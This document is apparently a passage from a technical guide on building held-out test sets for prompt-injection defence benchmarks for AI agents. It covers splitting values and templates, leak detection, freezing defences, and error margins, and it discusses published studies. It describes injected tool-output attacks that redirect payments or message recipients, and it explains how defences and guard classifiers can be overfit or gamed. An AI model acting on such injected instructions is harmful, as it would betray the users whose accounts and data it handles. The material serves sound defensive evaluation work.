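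A difference in scores between the old and new sets doesn't always mean that the new values are unfair, because the undefended model may have seen a public benchmark during training. A second set of new values can help to tell which explanation is right. If the two new sets give similar scores and the old one differs, the model's familiarity with the old values is a more likely explanation than an unlucky draw of new ones. This isn't certain, since both new sets come from the same pools and could be harder in the same way.

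Deleting individual variants because the attack failed on them would raise the ASR artificially, since attacks also fail by chance. Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting outliers instead. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and there may be a shortcut if agents succeed only on hard tasks. The designer should remove a variant only after finding a specific fault, and should apply the same rule to both sets. The designer should not use results from defended agents to make this decision, because they could lead to keeping the variants that favour a particular defence.

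### An acceptance checklist

The checks that take the least effort to run come first, and only the last two need a language model. If a variant fails any of the first six checks, the designer records the reason, fixes any fault in the template and draws new values.

1. Every file parses, and no slot or required field is empty.
2. After a two-way exchange of old and new values, the variant matches the original test.
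3. The attack text is somewhere an outsider can write, asks for something its author has no right to decide, and leaves intact everything the user's task needs.
4. The reference solution, with the new values, completes the user's task in a fresh environment.
5. During that replay, the tool output includes the attack text.
6. The checker gives the expected verdict on all five scripted runs.
7. An undefended agent runs every variant with and without the attack, and the designer investigates any task it never completes and any attack it never sees.
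8. Across the development and held-out sets, the undefended agent's utility, exposure and ASR differ by no more than the margin chosen in advance. If they differ by more, the designer looks for the cause in the pools and redraws the whole set.

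## Splitting development from held-out variants

Once the variants have passed their checks, the designer decides which ones the builders of a defence may see. That choice limits what a good held-out score can show. Suppose the builders have seen the billing test with one customer, and the held-out set contains the same test with another. A good score then shows that the defence doesn't depend on the first customer's details, but not that it would protect an agent that books travel or stop a different kind of attack.

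### Matching the split to the claim

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that the wider the range of tasks an agent should handle, the more its held-out tests should differ from those its developers used. It distinguishes four levels of generality, and the last column below shows how each applies to a defence.

| Level | What the benchmark measures | What to hold out | Example for the billing test |
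|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under fixed conditions | New samples of the same kind | A new customer and new domains in the usual formats |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions | Samples of a different kind | Customer IDs in a new format |
| Domain-general | Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | A template for issuing refunds |
| General-purpose | Tasks in several domains | Whole domains | Templates for a travel agent |

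The first two rows cover parameter overfitting. Unseen templates support the wider claims in the other two rows. These levels leave out the kind of attack, which a security benchmark also has to consider because a defence may face a new kind of attack on a familiar task.

In the same paper, Kapoor and colleagues sorted 17 agent benchmarks by level of generality, guessing where the designers hadn't made their aim clear. Only five had a suitable held-out set or a stated plan to add one: the single distribution-specific benchmark, three of the six task-specific ones and one of the eight domain-general ones. Seven had no held-out set of any kind and no stated plan for one. The counts date from July 2024, and many agent benchmarks have appeared since.

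Their main example also shows what new values can miss. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, and the top agent on its leaderboard at the time, STeP, completed 35.8% of them. STeP used hand-written procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To open a Reddit user's profile, for instance, it added "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. A new user name would not break this procedure, but a change in the site's address format would, and the procedure is no help on a website outside the benchmark. (Kapoor and colleagues don't blame STeP's developers, who had set out to write procedures for known tasks.)

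### A held-out set in two parts

A benchmark for parameter overfitting should therefore have two held-out parts, both with new values. The first uses templates for which the defence's builders have development variants, and the second uses templates they have never seen. The second part is needed to catch a defence that works like STeP, but if it were the only part, nobody could tell whether a defence failed because of the new values or the new templates.

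The attack success rates in this grid are invented, on the assumption that attacks on an undefended agent succeed 40% of the time in every column.

| What the defence depends on | Development variants | Known templates, new values | Unseen templates, new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| Templates | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| Some of each | 2% | 20% | 40% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% | 2% |

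The known templates with new values differ from the development variants only in their values, so a rise between the two suggests that the defence overfit to the development values. The unseen templates also use new values, so a further rise on them suggests that the defence overfit to the known templates as well.

A defence that depends on the development values has already lost its protection before the templates change, so the grid can't show whether it depends on the templates too. The designer can test this by filling the unseen templates with development values. Defence A would still block billing-archive.example in a travel test, which would show that it depends only on the values. These extra variants must also stay secret because they contain the unseen templates.

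Unseen templates may also be easier or harder than known ones. The designer can reduce this risk by writing all the templates before choosing the unseen ones at random within each application and type of attack. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), a benchmark of agents that work with business software, uses this kind of stratified sampling to hold out about 20% of its closed scenarios. The designer should still run an undefended agent on both parts, since random assignment can leave one part harder than the other when there are few templates.

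A claim that a defence works with unseen tools or against unseen types of attack needs its own held-out set. The designer should also remove the held-out tools' names and descriptions from the tool lists in the development environments. Otherwise, the defence's builders can write rules for those tools even though no development task uses them.

### Values on both sides

A split *leaks* when the development side contains information that should occur only on the held-out side. The simplest leak is a shared value, such as the bank account that appears in several of AgentDojo's attacker tasks. The remedy is to divide each pool of values in two before generating any variants, then fill development variants from one half and held-out variants from the other.

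The split between development and held-out variants should follow whatever a defence is likely to store. Email addresses should be split by domain, because a blocklist entry for ledger-copy.example covers every address there. The split should also be random. If development customers had numbers below 5000 and held-out customers had higher ones, the two sets would differ in range as well as in individual values.

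Some overlap between development and held-out variants is deliberate. For example, the role-reversed variant of the billing test works only because the builders have already seen the two addresses it swaps. The designer should label such variants and score them separately from those with new values.

### Variants of the same template

If the designer draws the held-out variants at random from a single list, almost every template will end up in both the development and held-out sets. That is fine for the part of the held-out set that uses known templates, but it leaves few or no templates for the part meant to use unseen ones. *Grouped assignment* avoids this by assigning each template to one set along with all its variants. Closely related templates, such as the billing test and a reworded version of it, should share a group.

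In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested guards against a tool that behaves normally in three trial calls, then does harm when the final call meets a hidden condition. Each malicious case has a safe counterpart with the same task and tool. They split 1,970 cases into five parts, called folds, and tested on each fold in turn after training on the other four. They used grouped assignment, keeping each malicious case and its counterpart in the same fold.

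Each of their groups combines one task with one attack. That rule by itself would allow the same task to appear in another fold with a different attack, so a designer who wants unseen templates should group by task.

Yan and colleagues took precautions against two other leaks. They removed task and variant IDs from the guard's input, in case these revealed the answer, and they used only the training folds to choose the score at which the guard rejects a call. Anyone building a defence with such a threshold should likewise set it on development variants.

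Their results also show why held-out sets need harmless cases. Their main measure starts at 100 and subtracts two points for each percent of malicious calls the guard accepts and 1.5 for each percent of normal calls it rejects. The guard scored 84.2 with grouped folds but only 56.9 on unseen families of tools from two other benchmarks. The score fell because the guard rejected 25.5% of normal calls, up from 5.0%, even though it accepted fewer malicious calls, 2.4% against 4.2%. In a separate test with 1,040 harmful cases and no harmless ones, a version of the guard detected 99.52%, which on its own would suggest no problem with unseen tools.

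### Shared attack wording

Changing account numbers tests little if every attack uses the same wording. AgentDojo's standard attack, for example, puts the hostile request between fixed tags and presents it as an important message. A defence that deletes anything between those tags will stop the attack whatever the account number. The development and held-out sets therefore both need several attack wordings, and the held-out set needs some that the defence's builders haven't seen.

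The designer should change wording and values separately, for the same reason as templates and values. A fully crossed design has four sets for each known template, one for each combination of old or new wording with old or new values. The set with old wording and new values measures parameter overfitting. The set with new wording and new values can expose a defence that combines a phrase detector with a blocklist, because the detector may still catch the old wording when only the values change, and the blocklist may still catch the old values when only the wording changes.

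### Assigning groups and searching for duplicates

Assigning templates by hand allows a designer to favour one side without noticing. A *hash function* avoids this. It turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text:

```
group  = template.family              # not the variant's own ID
number = SHA256(secret_key + group) mod 100
side   = "unseen" if number < 30 else "known"
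```

Every variant in a family goes to the same side of the split, and adding a new template doesn't move existing ones. The designer should fix the key before running any defence, and keep it secret so that others can't work out the split from a list of names. The same method can divide a pool of domains.

With only a few dozen templates, this rule could put most of the banking tests on one side of the split by chance. It is then better to rank the templates by their numbers within each combination of application and attack type, take the lowest 30% in each group, and save the assignments.

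Two searches can then check the split. The first looks for held-out values in everything the builders will receive, including tests, documentation, example runs and logs. The second finds tests that share a template by replacing every value with the name of its slot and comparing the results. Two billing tests that differ only in the customer then become identical, even if someone labelled them as different families.

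This method misses templates that differ by a few words. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to look for near matches. Their guard model checks each tool call before it runs. They trained it on one dataset and three of the ten domains in Agent Security Bench, and tested it on the other seven domains and two further datasets, one of them AgentDojo. They found the most similar training case for each test case, and counted the test case as not leaked if the similarity was below 0.9.

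When user instructions and tool descriptions were compared together, the highest similarity was 0.861, below the 0.9 limit. On instructions alone, the highest was 0.920, and about 1.5% of the AgentDojo cases reached the limit. But the comparison leaves out the attack text, even though Agent Security Bench supplied attacks to both sides. Embeddings are useful for finding related templates, but finding a single account number that recurs in otherwise different tests requires an exact search.

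### AgentRedGuard: holding out integrations and attack types

Dingeto and Leeney's benchmark has 215 scenarios across 24 *integrations*, outside services such as Gmail and Salesforce that an agent reaches through tools. A language model writes a new attack text for each run. Dingeto and Leeney used these runs to build AgentRedGuard, a small classifier that reads tool outputs before the agent does. Their data had 660 outputs with attacks and 3,070 without.

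They held out integrations, attack types and attack-writing models. They left four integrations out of training, and they trained three more versions of the classifier, each without one type of attack. They also tested on attacks from two models that had written none of the training attacks.

| Held out of training | Attacks tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, Linear, Salesforce and Google Calendar | 133 | 99.2% |
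| Attacks that put a hostile link in the agent's reply | 146 | 87.0% |
| Attacks that change the content of a message | 176 | 88.6% |
| Attacks that change the destination | 338 | 81.7% |
| Attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini | 269 | 85.5% |
| Attacks written by Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 90.0% |

The near-perfect result for unseen integrations is the weakest evidence of the three. Each of the four unseen integrations has a similar product among the other 20: Microsoft Teams for Slack, Jira for Linear, HubSpot for Salesforce and Outlook Calendar for Google Calendar. The same two models wrote the attacks on both sides of the split, and all the attack types occurred in training. Detection was lower when the attack type or the attacking model was new. Each test held out only one of these factors, so the table doesn't give a detection rate for a new type of attack in a new integration.

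None of these tests isolates parameter overfitting. Dingeto and Leeney list recurring domains, such as compliance-relay.io, among the signs that a small classifier can learn. Each scenario's success criterion also requires the attack to produce a specific string, often a web address or an email recipient. A new attacking model would normally have to use the same string in the same scenario, so the test with new attackers changes the wording but probably keeps many of the values. Replacing those strings in the scenarios and the success criteria would show how much the classifier relies on them.

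The split was weaker for the harmless cases, because Dingeto and Leeney held out individual outputs but not the integrations they came from. AgentRedGuard flagged none of the 110 realistic harmless outputs, but these came from familiar integrations. Yan and colleagues found that false refusals rose on unseen tools, so it would be worth running the same test on unseen integrations.

Dingeto and Leeney also found a leak that their held-out set didn't reveal. They trained another version of the classifier on the user's request as well as the tool output, and it scored perfectly on the held-out cases. They then paired harmless outputs with requests from attack scenarios, and attacks with requests from harmless scenarios. The classifier now flagged 80% of the harmless outputs and only 60% of the attacks. It had learned which requests came from attack scenarios, and the held-out cases had the same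 pattern. A benchmark can prevent this by running every user task both with and without an attack.

### SPILLWAY: new tests after a look at the old ones

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) had a different problem, because some of its test cases had already influenced the defence. The defence checks where each action would send something. It allows a destination that the user named, or that a tool returned in a dedicated field such as an email's sender or a payment's recipient. Like defence B in the billing example, it looks up destinations during the run. It also removes text that matches its rules for detecting instructions to the agent, and a language model can approve some actions that the destination check refused.

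Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on 389 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AutoDojo, a collection of AgentDojo attacks that a program had optimised against particular defences. The attacks in this set targeted Progent. An earlier version of SPILLWAY let four of them through (two in banking, one in Slack and one in travel). Lim and colleagues used these four to write new rules about addresses and changes of payee, after which none of the 389 attacks succeeded. But because the 389 include the four used to write the rules, this result doesn't show whether the rules would stop other attacks.

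They therefore ran two more sets of 144 banking pairs from AutoDojo, which they had not used when writing the rules.

| Banking set (144 pairs) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Optimised against Progent, before the new rules | 2 |
| The same set, after the new rules | 0 |
| Held out, optimised against DRIFT, another defence | 2 (1 by AgentDojo's checker) |
| Held out, optimised against an undefended agent | 0 |

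With the new rules, SPILLWAY had an ASR of 1.4% on the held-out attacks optimised against DRIFT. This is low, but no better than its ASR on the original set before they were added. The result gives no sign that the rules help beyond the cases that prompted them, and the score of zero on the original set alone would not have shown this. The rules may still be useful, because the held-out attacks differ from the original ones and nobody reported how the older version performs on them.

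Only 18 of the 36 attack texts in the other held-out set came from the optimiser. The rest use AgentDojo's standard wording, which SPILLWAY has a rule to remove, so the set is an easier test than its size suggests. The runs on both held-out sets also used an earlier build than the main results, so they don't test the final version.

Neither set tests new values or templates. AgentDojo's whole banking suite has 144 pairs, so each held-out set covers the same tasks as the original. The attacker's account numbers are presumably the same too, because AgentDojo's checker looks for them. Lim and colleagues held out the wording of the attacks, which suits their rules about wording. New account numbers would probably make little difference to the destination check. Unseen tools could matter more, because SPILLWAY identifies which tools send things and which fields hold destinations by matching their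 names against a fixed list of words.

Their procedure is still a good model for benchmark designers. Once a failed test has influenced a defence, that test and any closely related tests belong in the development set, and only new tests can measure how well the defence works.

### How many templates, and how many variants of each

A generator can produce a hundred variants of one template in seconds, whereas a person needs hours to write and check a new template. But variants of one template tend to give similar results, so adding them to the held-out set provides less evidence than adding the same number of new templates. For example, an agent that never opens the file containing the attack will not encounter it in any of the hundred variants.

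A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. With T templates and m variants of each, the number of independent tests that would give equally precise results is about

T × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the results are within a template. It is 0 if two variants of one template are no more alike than variants of different templates, and 1 if they always give the same result. The table shows the equivalent number of independent tests for 400 variants.

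| Templates × variants of each | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 40 | 82 | 20 |
| 40 × 10 | 211 | 73 |
| 100 × 4 | 308 | 160 |
| 400 × 1 | 400 | 400 |

With ten templates and ρ at 0.5, variants cannot provide more information than 20 independent tests, however many are added. The same caution applies to AgentRedGuard's 133 attacks from unseen integrations. The benchmark has only 25 scenarios for Slack, Google Calendar and Salesforce combined, plus those for Linear, so many of the 133 attacks must share a scenario.

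More variants do help when the results depend strongly on the values. They are also more useful for measuring parameter overfitting than for estimating overall security, because overfitting is measured by comparing old and new values within the same template, so differences in difficulty between templates largely cancel out. But extra variants add little if they all expose the same fault. For example, Defence A fails on any domain missing from its list, so testing a tenth new domain would reveal nothing new after the first two or three.

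A reasonable starting point is about 40 known templates and 20 unseen ones, with three to five held-out variants of each. For a known template, these could include one that changes only the attacker's value, one that changes every value and one that reverses the roles. These numbers are a judgement, and the designer can improve on them by first running an undefended agent on several variants of about ten templates. If variants of the same template nearly always give the same result, the designer should spend the remaining effort on writing more templates. If the results often differ, the designer should repeat some variants unchanged to see how much of the variation is due to chance, and add variants only if changing the values affects the results.

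Giving builders more development values may reduce parameter overfitting. A classifier trained on one attacker domain per template can easily memorise that domain, but one trained on 20 domains per template is more likely to learn a general pattern. To compare defences fairly, the designer should give all builders the same development variants and publish how many distinct values they contain.

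## Keeping held-out variants from shaping the defence

A held-out set measures overfitting only as long as its results have no influence on the defence. Keeping the cases secret isn't enough, because builders can also adapt to scores, error messages and logs. The designer and the builders should therefore agree on a procedure before the evaluation starts:

1. The designer writes down the analysis.
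2. The builders freeze the defence, including its prompts, thresholds and policies.
3. The designer publishes a hash of the held-out set.
4. The designer runs the evaluation once.
5. The designer logs every access to the held-out set.
6. The designer reports every deviation from the plan.

### Writing down the analysis

The plan states the main comparison, the number of runs per variant, the reasons for excluding a run and how to handle runs that fail for technical reasons. Without a plan, an evaluator can make these choices after seeing which ones favour the defence.

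Millstone, Akidau and colleagues followed such a plan in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026). They tested a policy that sits between an agent and its tools, blocks forbidden calls and removes protected data from the results. Their 71 tasks, in 35 clusters of related scenarios, use simulated versions of the business applications Jira and ServiceNow. Before the first run, they listed the tasks, policies, prompts, model settings, scoring code and rules for missing results in a manifest file. They planned to run each task three times with each of 17 combinations of model and defence, 3,621 runs in all, and not to stop early.

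A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden action was carried out. In the main comparison, 57.6% of runs failed with written rules in the prompt, and 0.2% failed when the policy was added.

### Freezing the defence

The freeze has to cover everything that can change a verdict, including code, prompts, detection thresholds, policies and word lists. The agent's model and tools should also stay the same. Companies can update hosted models without notice, so it is safest to run the defended and undefended agents over the same few days.

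*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-call policy that compares the effects of each call with what the user's request authorises. A compiler works out the permissions from the request, the tool descriptions and the organisation's rules. It doesn't read injected text, attack labels or the judge model's verdicts, so it can't copy an attacker's address from a test. Li and colleagues froze the policies and tool descriptions before the final runs, and their manifest records a hash of the policy configuration.

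Freezing can't remove what the builders already know. For PACE, Li and colleagues developed separate policies for each of eight published benchmarks, using public interfaces, task formats and development tests. Millstone and colleagues assembled their tasks partly from existing policy components and templates, and don't claim that every ingredient was new. In both studies, the freeze rules out changes made in response to the final results, but only a test with new values would show whether the policies already depended on the old ones.

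Developers can also freeze the benchmark while they keep changing the defence. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, did this with 313 cases for a defence that checks an agent's commands before they run on a computer. Jing finalised the cases before testing any version and never changed them. Running them exposed four faults in the defence, which Jing repaired. For example, one version blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse an old approval. After Jing limited each approval to a single use, the defence blocked all of them.

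Jing's versions can be compared with each other because they were tested on the same fixed cases. But those cases also guided the repairs, so they had become development variants by the time the final ASR of 7.7% was measured, against 98.3% with no defence. The same happened to the second AgentTrust corpus once Yang began adding rules for it.

### Publishing a hash

SHA-256, the hash function used earlier to assign templates to sets, also lets a designer commit to a set of files without revealing them. The designer publishes the files' hash, and anyone who receives the files later can recompute it, since changing even one character would produce a different hash. The builders should also publish a hash of the frozen defence before either side hands anything over. Then the designer can't choose cases to suit a particular defence, and the builders can't replace the version they submitted without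 being detected.

A plain hash can reveal the set. Suppose the generator and its pools are public and the seed is a 32-bit number. There are only about 4.3 billion possible seeds, so a builder could generate the variants for each seed in turn until the hash matched. Adding a long random string, called a *salt*, before hashing prevents this:

```
for variant in held_out_set:
    salt = 32 random bytes               # keep secret
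    save(variant.id, salt)
    publish SHA256(salt + variant.files)
```

Hashing each variant separately lets the designer later reveal one disputed case, with its salt, and keep the others secret. A matching hash shows only that the files haven't changed. The cases may still be unfair, and someone may have seen them.

### Running once, and recording what happened

"Once" means one planned evaluation, which can include several runs of each variant. Language models often give different answers to the same input, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. When Jing gave three models the same 150 cases five times at that setting, all five answers agreed on only 49–71% of cases, depending on the model. The plan should therefore fix the number of runs, and every completed run should count. If an evaluator repeated only the runs in which an attack succeeded, the ASR would fall by chance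 alone.

Technical failures need a separate rule. Li and colleagues allow a technical failure rate of up to 5% for each reported result. They move any result above that limit out of the main table and list it separately with the causes of the failures.

The access log records who opened the held-out set, when, for which version of the defence, and what information they passed on. It should include trial runs and maintenance, since both can expose cases. Readers can also use it to see how many versions the designer tested, which they need to know to interpret the best score. If the agent uses a hosted model, the company running the model receives the text of every case the agent reads. The designer should log this too, and get the company's agreement not to keep the text or train on it.

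Most evaluations depart from their plan somewhere, and researchers can report how much each departure matters. In Millstone and colleagues' study, 39 runs didn't finish, 38 of them because of one fault in the program that ran the attacks. With each cluster weighted equally, the policy reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points. Depending on how the missing results are filled in, the reduction could be as low as 33.8 points or as high as 43.1. The researchers also found that the simulated applications had mishandled queries in 116 runs. Without those runs, the reduction is 40.5 points, so neither problem changes the conclusion.

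Corrections made after the results are known need particular care. Jing's defence appeared to refuse 11 of 54 harmless tasks (20.4%), but five of those refusals were later traced to an error in Jing's model of the operating system's restrictions, which treated reading a file as writing to it. Jing reports both the original rate and the corrected rate of 11.1%. This is good practice, but inspecting only the unfavourable results can improve a score and never worsen it. A designer who reviews refusals should therefore also inspect a sample of the successes by the same rules.

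### Tuning without reading the cases

Held-out information can easily reach the developers through logs. Suppose the defence crashes during the billing test and the designer sends its developers the error log, which includes the line "ledger-copy.example not found in list". The developers only wanted to fix the crash, but they now know a held-out domain. Removing the values from the log helps, but a message such as "unrecognised customer ID format" still reveals that the set contains new formats. It is safer for the designer to withhold the log, reproduce the crash on a development variant and send that reproduction instead.

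A held-out score can influence a defence even if its developers see nothing else. If defence A's developers learn that its ASR is 2% on the development variants and 40% on the held-out ones, they may make a real improvement by replacing its blocklist with a check of the customer record. They could also keep adding thousands of domains to the blocklist and resubmitting until the score fell. The two repairs might look equally good on the same held-out set, so the designer needs new values to tell them apart.

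The builders can also benefit from chance by submitting several versions and reporting the best. Suppose they test 20 versions on 200 independent cases, and every version has a true ASR of 10%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in each score, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

The lowest of 20 independent scores is expected to be about 1.87 standard errors below the average. With an average ASR of 10% and a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, the builders would expect to report an ASR of about 6% (10 − 1.87 × 2.1), even though no version is better than any other.

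| Versions tested | Expected lowest ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | About 7.6% |
| 20 | About 6% |
| 100 | About 5% |

The effect is usually smaller in practice because versions of one defence share most of their code and face the same cases, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the expected best of 20 would be about 8%. The builders can avoid the problem by using the development variants to choose a version and submitting only that one. If they have already used a held-out set to choose, a second held-out set will give an unbiased score for the chosen version.

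### Giving less feedback

A public leaderboard has to score many versions. Two methods from 2015 make this safer by limiting what each score reveals.

In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) compare a version's average score on the development set with its average on the held-out set. If the gap is below a slightly randomised threshold, the builders receive only the development score, which they already know. Otherwise they receive the held-out score with noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. Suppose the threshold is five points and a defence has an ASR of 2% on the development set. If its held-out ASR is 4%, the builders would receive 2%. If it is 40%, they would receive a figure near 40%. When the budget runs out, the designer needs a new held-out set.

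The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true average over all the cases the sets could have contained. This holds even if the builders choose each version in response to earlier answers, provided the held-out set is large enough. Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random labels, which no classifier can predict with more than 50% accuracy. When they reused an ordinary held-out set to select the classifier's inputs, its accuracy appeared to be above 60%, but with their method the estimate was close to 50%.

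*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if a version beats the previous best by more than a set step, and rounds the score to a multiple of that step. Suppose the step is five points and the best ASR so far is 10%. If a version scores 6%, the leaderboard still shows 10%, because the improvement isn't more than five points. If a version scores 4%, the leaderboard shows 5%. The luckiest of the 20 identical versions above would therefore usually leave the leaderboard unchanged.

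Blum and Hardt's guarantee covers only the best score on the leaderboard, which stays close to the true score of the best version submitted so far. For k versions and n independent cases, the error is at most about

(ln(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

apart from a constant factor. With 20 versions and 200 cases, this is 0.35, or 35 percentage points, which says almost nothing about a defence with an ASR of 10%. Reducing it to two points would take about 2.2 million cases. The formula describes the worst case, and the Ladder often does much better, but a small benchmark can't rely on the guarantee.

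Agent benchmarks also don't fit these assumptions well. Both guarantees require independent cases, but variants of one template tend to give similar results. The reusable holdout requires development and held-out cases to come from the same source, so its guarantee doesn't cover unseen templates. Both methods assume that the builders learn only the published number, so sharing even one log can invalidate the guarantee. "All the cases" means those that the designer's templates and pools can produce, which may not include the attacks a deployed agent will face.

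For a benchmark with a few hundred variants, a strict limit on submissions is more useful than either guarantee. The designer can still use the Ladder's rounding and minimum step, so that builders don't see small changes that are probably due to chance.

### What to publish

Publishing the test cases lets other people find mistakes in them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could correct AgentDojo's overwritten bill and faulty checker because the code was public. With a secret set, readers have to trust the designer's own checks. But builders can tune a defence on published cases, even without meaning to, and the cases may end up in the training data of future language models.

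*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and repair security flaws inserted into real software. The researchers published 100 tasks with the checkers, correct repairs and 4,400 records of agents' attempts, so others can reproduce those results and test new agents. They kept another 150 tasks private to measure progress on flaws whose repairs nobody has published.

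The 11 agents tested ranked similarly on both sets. Their pass rates on the two sets differed by an average of 2.7 points, regardless of direction, and averaged only about 0.7 points higher on the public set. Gemini 4 Argon led on the public tasks with 67.8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tied for first on the private ones with 67.0%, but differences of a few points are expected with sets of this size. The public tasks were released with these results, so the agents probably hadn't trained on them, and the figures provide a baseline. If later agents do much better on the public set alone, tuning or training on it will be a likely explanation.

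Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues say that the private tasks can't appear in training data. That depends on whether the companies that host the models train on the data they receive, because an agent sends parts of each task to its model.

A benchmark of generated variants can also publish some parts of the generator and withhold others:

| Published | What outsiders can check | What builders can tune on |
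|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Very little | The scores |
| Generator, checker, known templates and development values | Whether the code works on development variants | Known templates and formats |
| The above plus the held-out pools | Whether the held-out values are realistic | Every value that could occur |
| The above plus the seed | All variants of known templates | The same variants |

The second row is usually the best choice while the set is in use. Outsiders can find most checker faults on the development variants, because the same code scores both sets. The designer can ask an independent reviewer to inspect the held-out set in confidence for faults that occur only with new values or unseen templates. Releasing the rest once the set is no longer in use lets anyone check the earlier results.

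### When a held-out set becomes development data

As with SPILLWAY's failed tests, a held-out set becomes development data for a team once the team changes its defence in response to anything it learned from the set. This is true whether the change fixes a real bug or memorises a domain. The earlier score remains valid for the earlier version, but testing the new version requires new variants. Other teams can still use the old set as held-out data unless the cases have been published or the first team has shared cases, logs or detailed results with them.

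A designer can sometimes correct a faulty checker without retiring the held-out set. If they saved each run's tool calls and final environment, they can rescore every defence with the corrected code and report both the original and corrected results. But if the builders had to see a case to dispute its verdict, that case can no longer count as held out.

The designer should reserve several sets of values at the start, each from its own part of the pools. New values take much less work to produce than new templates, so it makes sense to use known templates with new values for interim evaluations and save the unseen templates for the final one.

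### Treating rival defences fairly

Researchers often compare a new defence with older ones on their own benchmark. They have tuned the new defence, while an older one may still have settings from another benchmark. The older defence can then score badly because nobody adapted it to the tools in the test.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) describes a defence that learns which sequences of tool calls are normal from an agent's earlier legitimate runs. According to the paper, Progent instead needs a separate policy for each agent, which a person has to verify. Running Progent on a new benchmark therefore means writing or generating policies for that benchmark. If the developers of a new defence rush this step, Progent will look worse than it is. If they look at the test cases first, Progent's score may be too high and will no longer be a held-out result.

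Agent-Sentry also has to adapt to each agent, but it does so by learning from earlier runs. One of its checks allows a call if the sensitive values are on a list of known values and come from trusted sources. Calls with unfamiliar values go to a language model, which decides whether they match the user's request. A held-out variant with a new account manager would therefore test the language model more than the list. If the earlier runs included legitimate runs of the held-out variants, the new manager's address would already be on the list and the test would lose its purpose.

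A fair comparison gives every defence's builders the same development variants, the same information about which tools and records are trusted, and a similar amount of time for tuning. Ideally, each defence's own authors or someone with no stake in the result does the tuning. All the defences should then be frozen before the same evaluation, with the same number of attempts for each. The designer should publish the policies written for rival defences so that those defences' authors can point out mistakes.

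## Measuring the gap and reading it

After the final evaluation, the designer has four attack success rates: with and without the defence, on the development variants and on held-out variants of the same templates. (Unseen templates need a separate comparison because their tasks differ as well as their values.) The *raw gap* is the rise in the defended agent's ASR:

raw gap = defended held-out ASR − defended development ASR

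New values can also make attacks easier or harder against any agent. The *corrected gap* allows for this by subtracting the change in the undefended agent's ASR:

corrected gap = (defended held-out − defended development) − (undefended held-out − undefended development)

The same formulas work for utility, except that a negative gap is the bad result. If utility falls from 82% to 70% with the defence and from 85% to 84% without it, the corrected utility gap is −12 − (−1) = −11 points. Utility without attack and utility under attack each need a separate gap.

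### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 40 templates, each with one development variant and five held-out variants that replace every value. The designer runs each variant once with the defence and once without it. These results are invented:

| | Development | Held-out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 24 of 40 (60%) | 116 of 200 (58%) | −2 points |
| Defended agent | 2 of 40 (5%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | +16 points |

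The raw gap is 16 points. The corrected gap is 16 − (−2) = 18 points, because the new values made attacks on the undefended agent slightly less successful.

Subtraction works well here because the undefended agent's ASR hardly changed, but it can mislead when that change is large. Suppose the undefended ASR halves from 60% to 30%, and a defence stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on both sets. Its ASR falls from 6% to 3%, yet the corrected gap is −3 − (−30) = 27 points, which looks like severe overfitting. The designer should therefore also calculate the share of otherwise successful attacks that the defence stops, which is 1 − (defended ASR ÷ undefended ASR). In the hypothetical case this share stays at 90%. In the worked example it falls from 92% to 64%, which agrees with the corrected gap.

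### The uncertainty of each rate

With a within-template correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the formula used earlier to choose the number of templates reduces the 200 held-out runs to 200 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 67 independent tests. The 95% margin of error around 21% is

1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 67) = 9.8 percentage points.

If the designer treated all 200 runs as independent, they would calculate a margin of error of 5.6 points and report a range of 15–27%, which is narrower than the 11–31% the results support.

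Published values of ρ vary widely. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need tools and reasoning. The correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty level. Those runs repeated identical questions, so results may correlate less across variants with different values. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports a closer parallel, school mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages. Accounting for the repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) has about 45 industrial maintenance questions generated from each rule, with an average ρ of 0.90, so its several thousand questions give only about as much information as 130 independent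 ones. Designers should therefore estimate ρ from their own runs, separately for the defended and undefended agents.

The development result of 2 in 40 is also uncertain. The usual formula gives 5% plus or minus 6.8 points, a range that extends below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of independent tests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 2 in 40 it gives 1.4–16.5%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 cases, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

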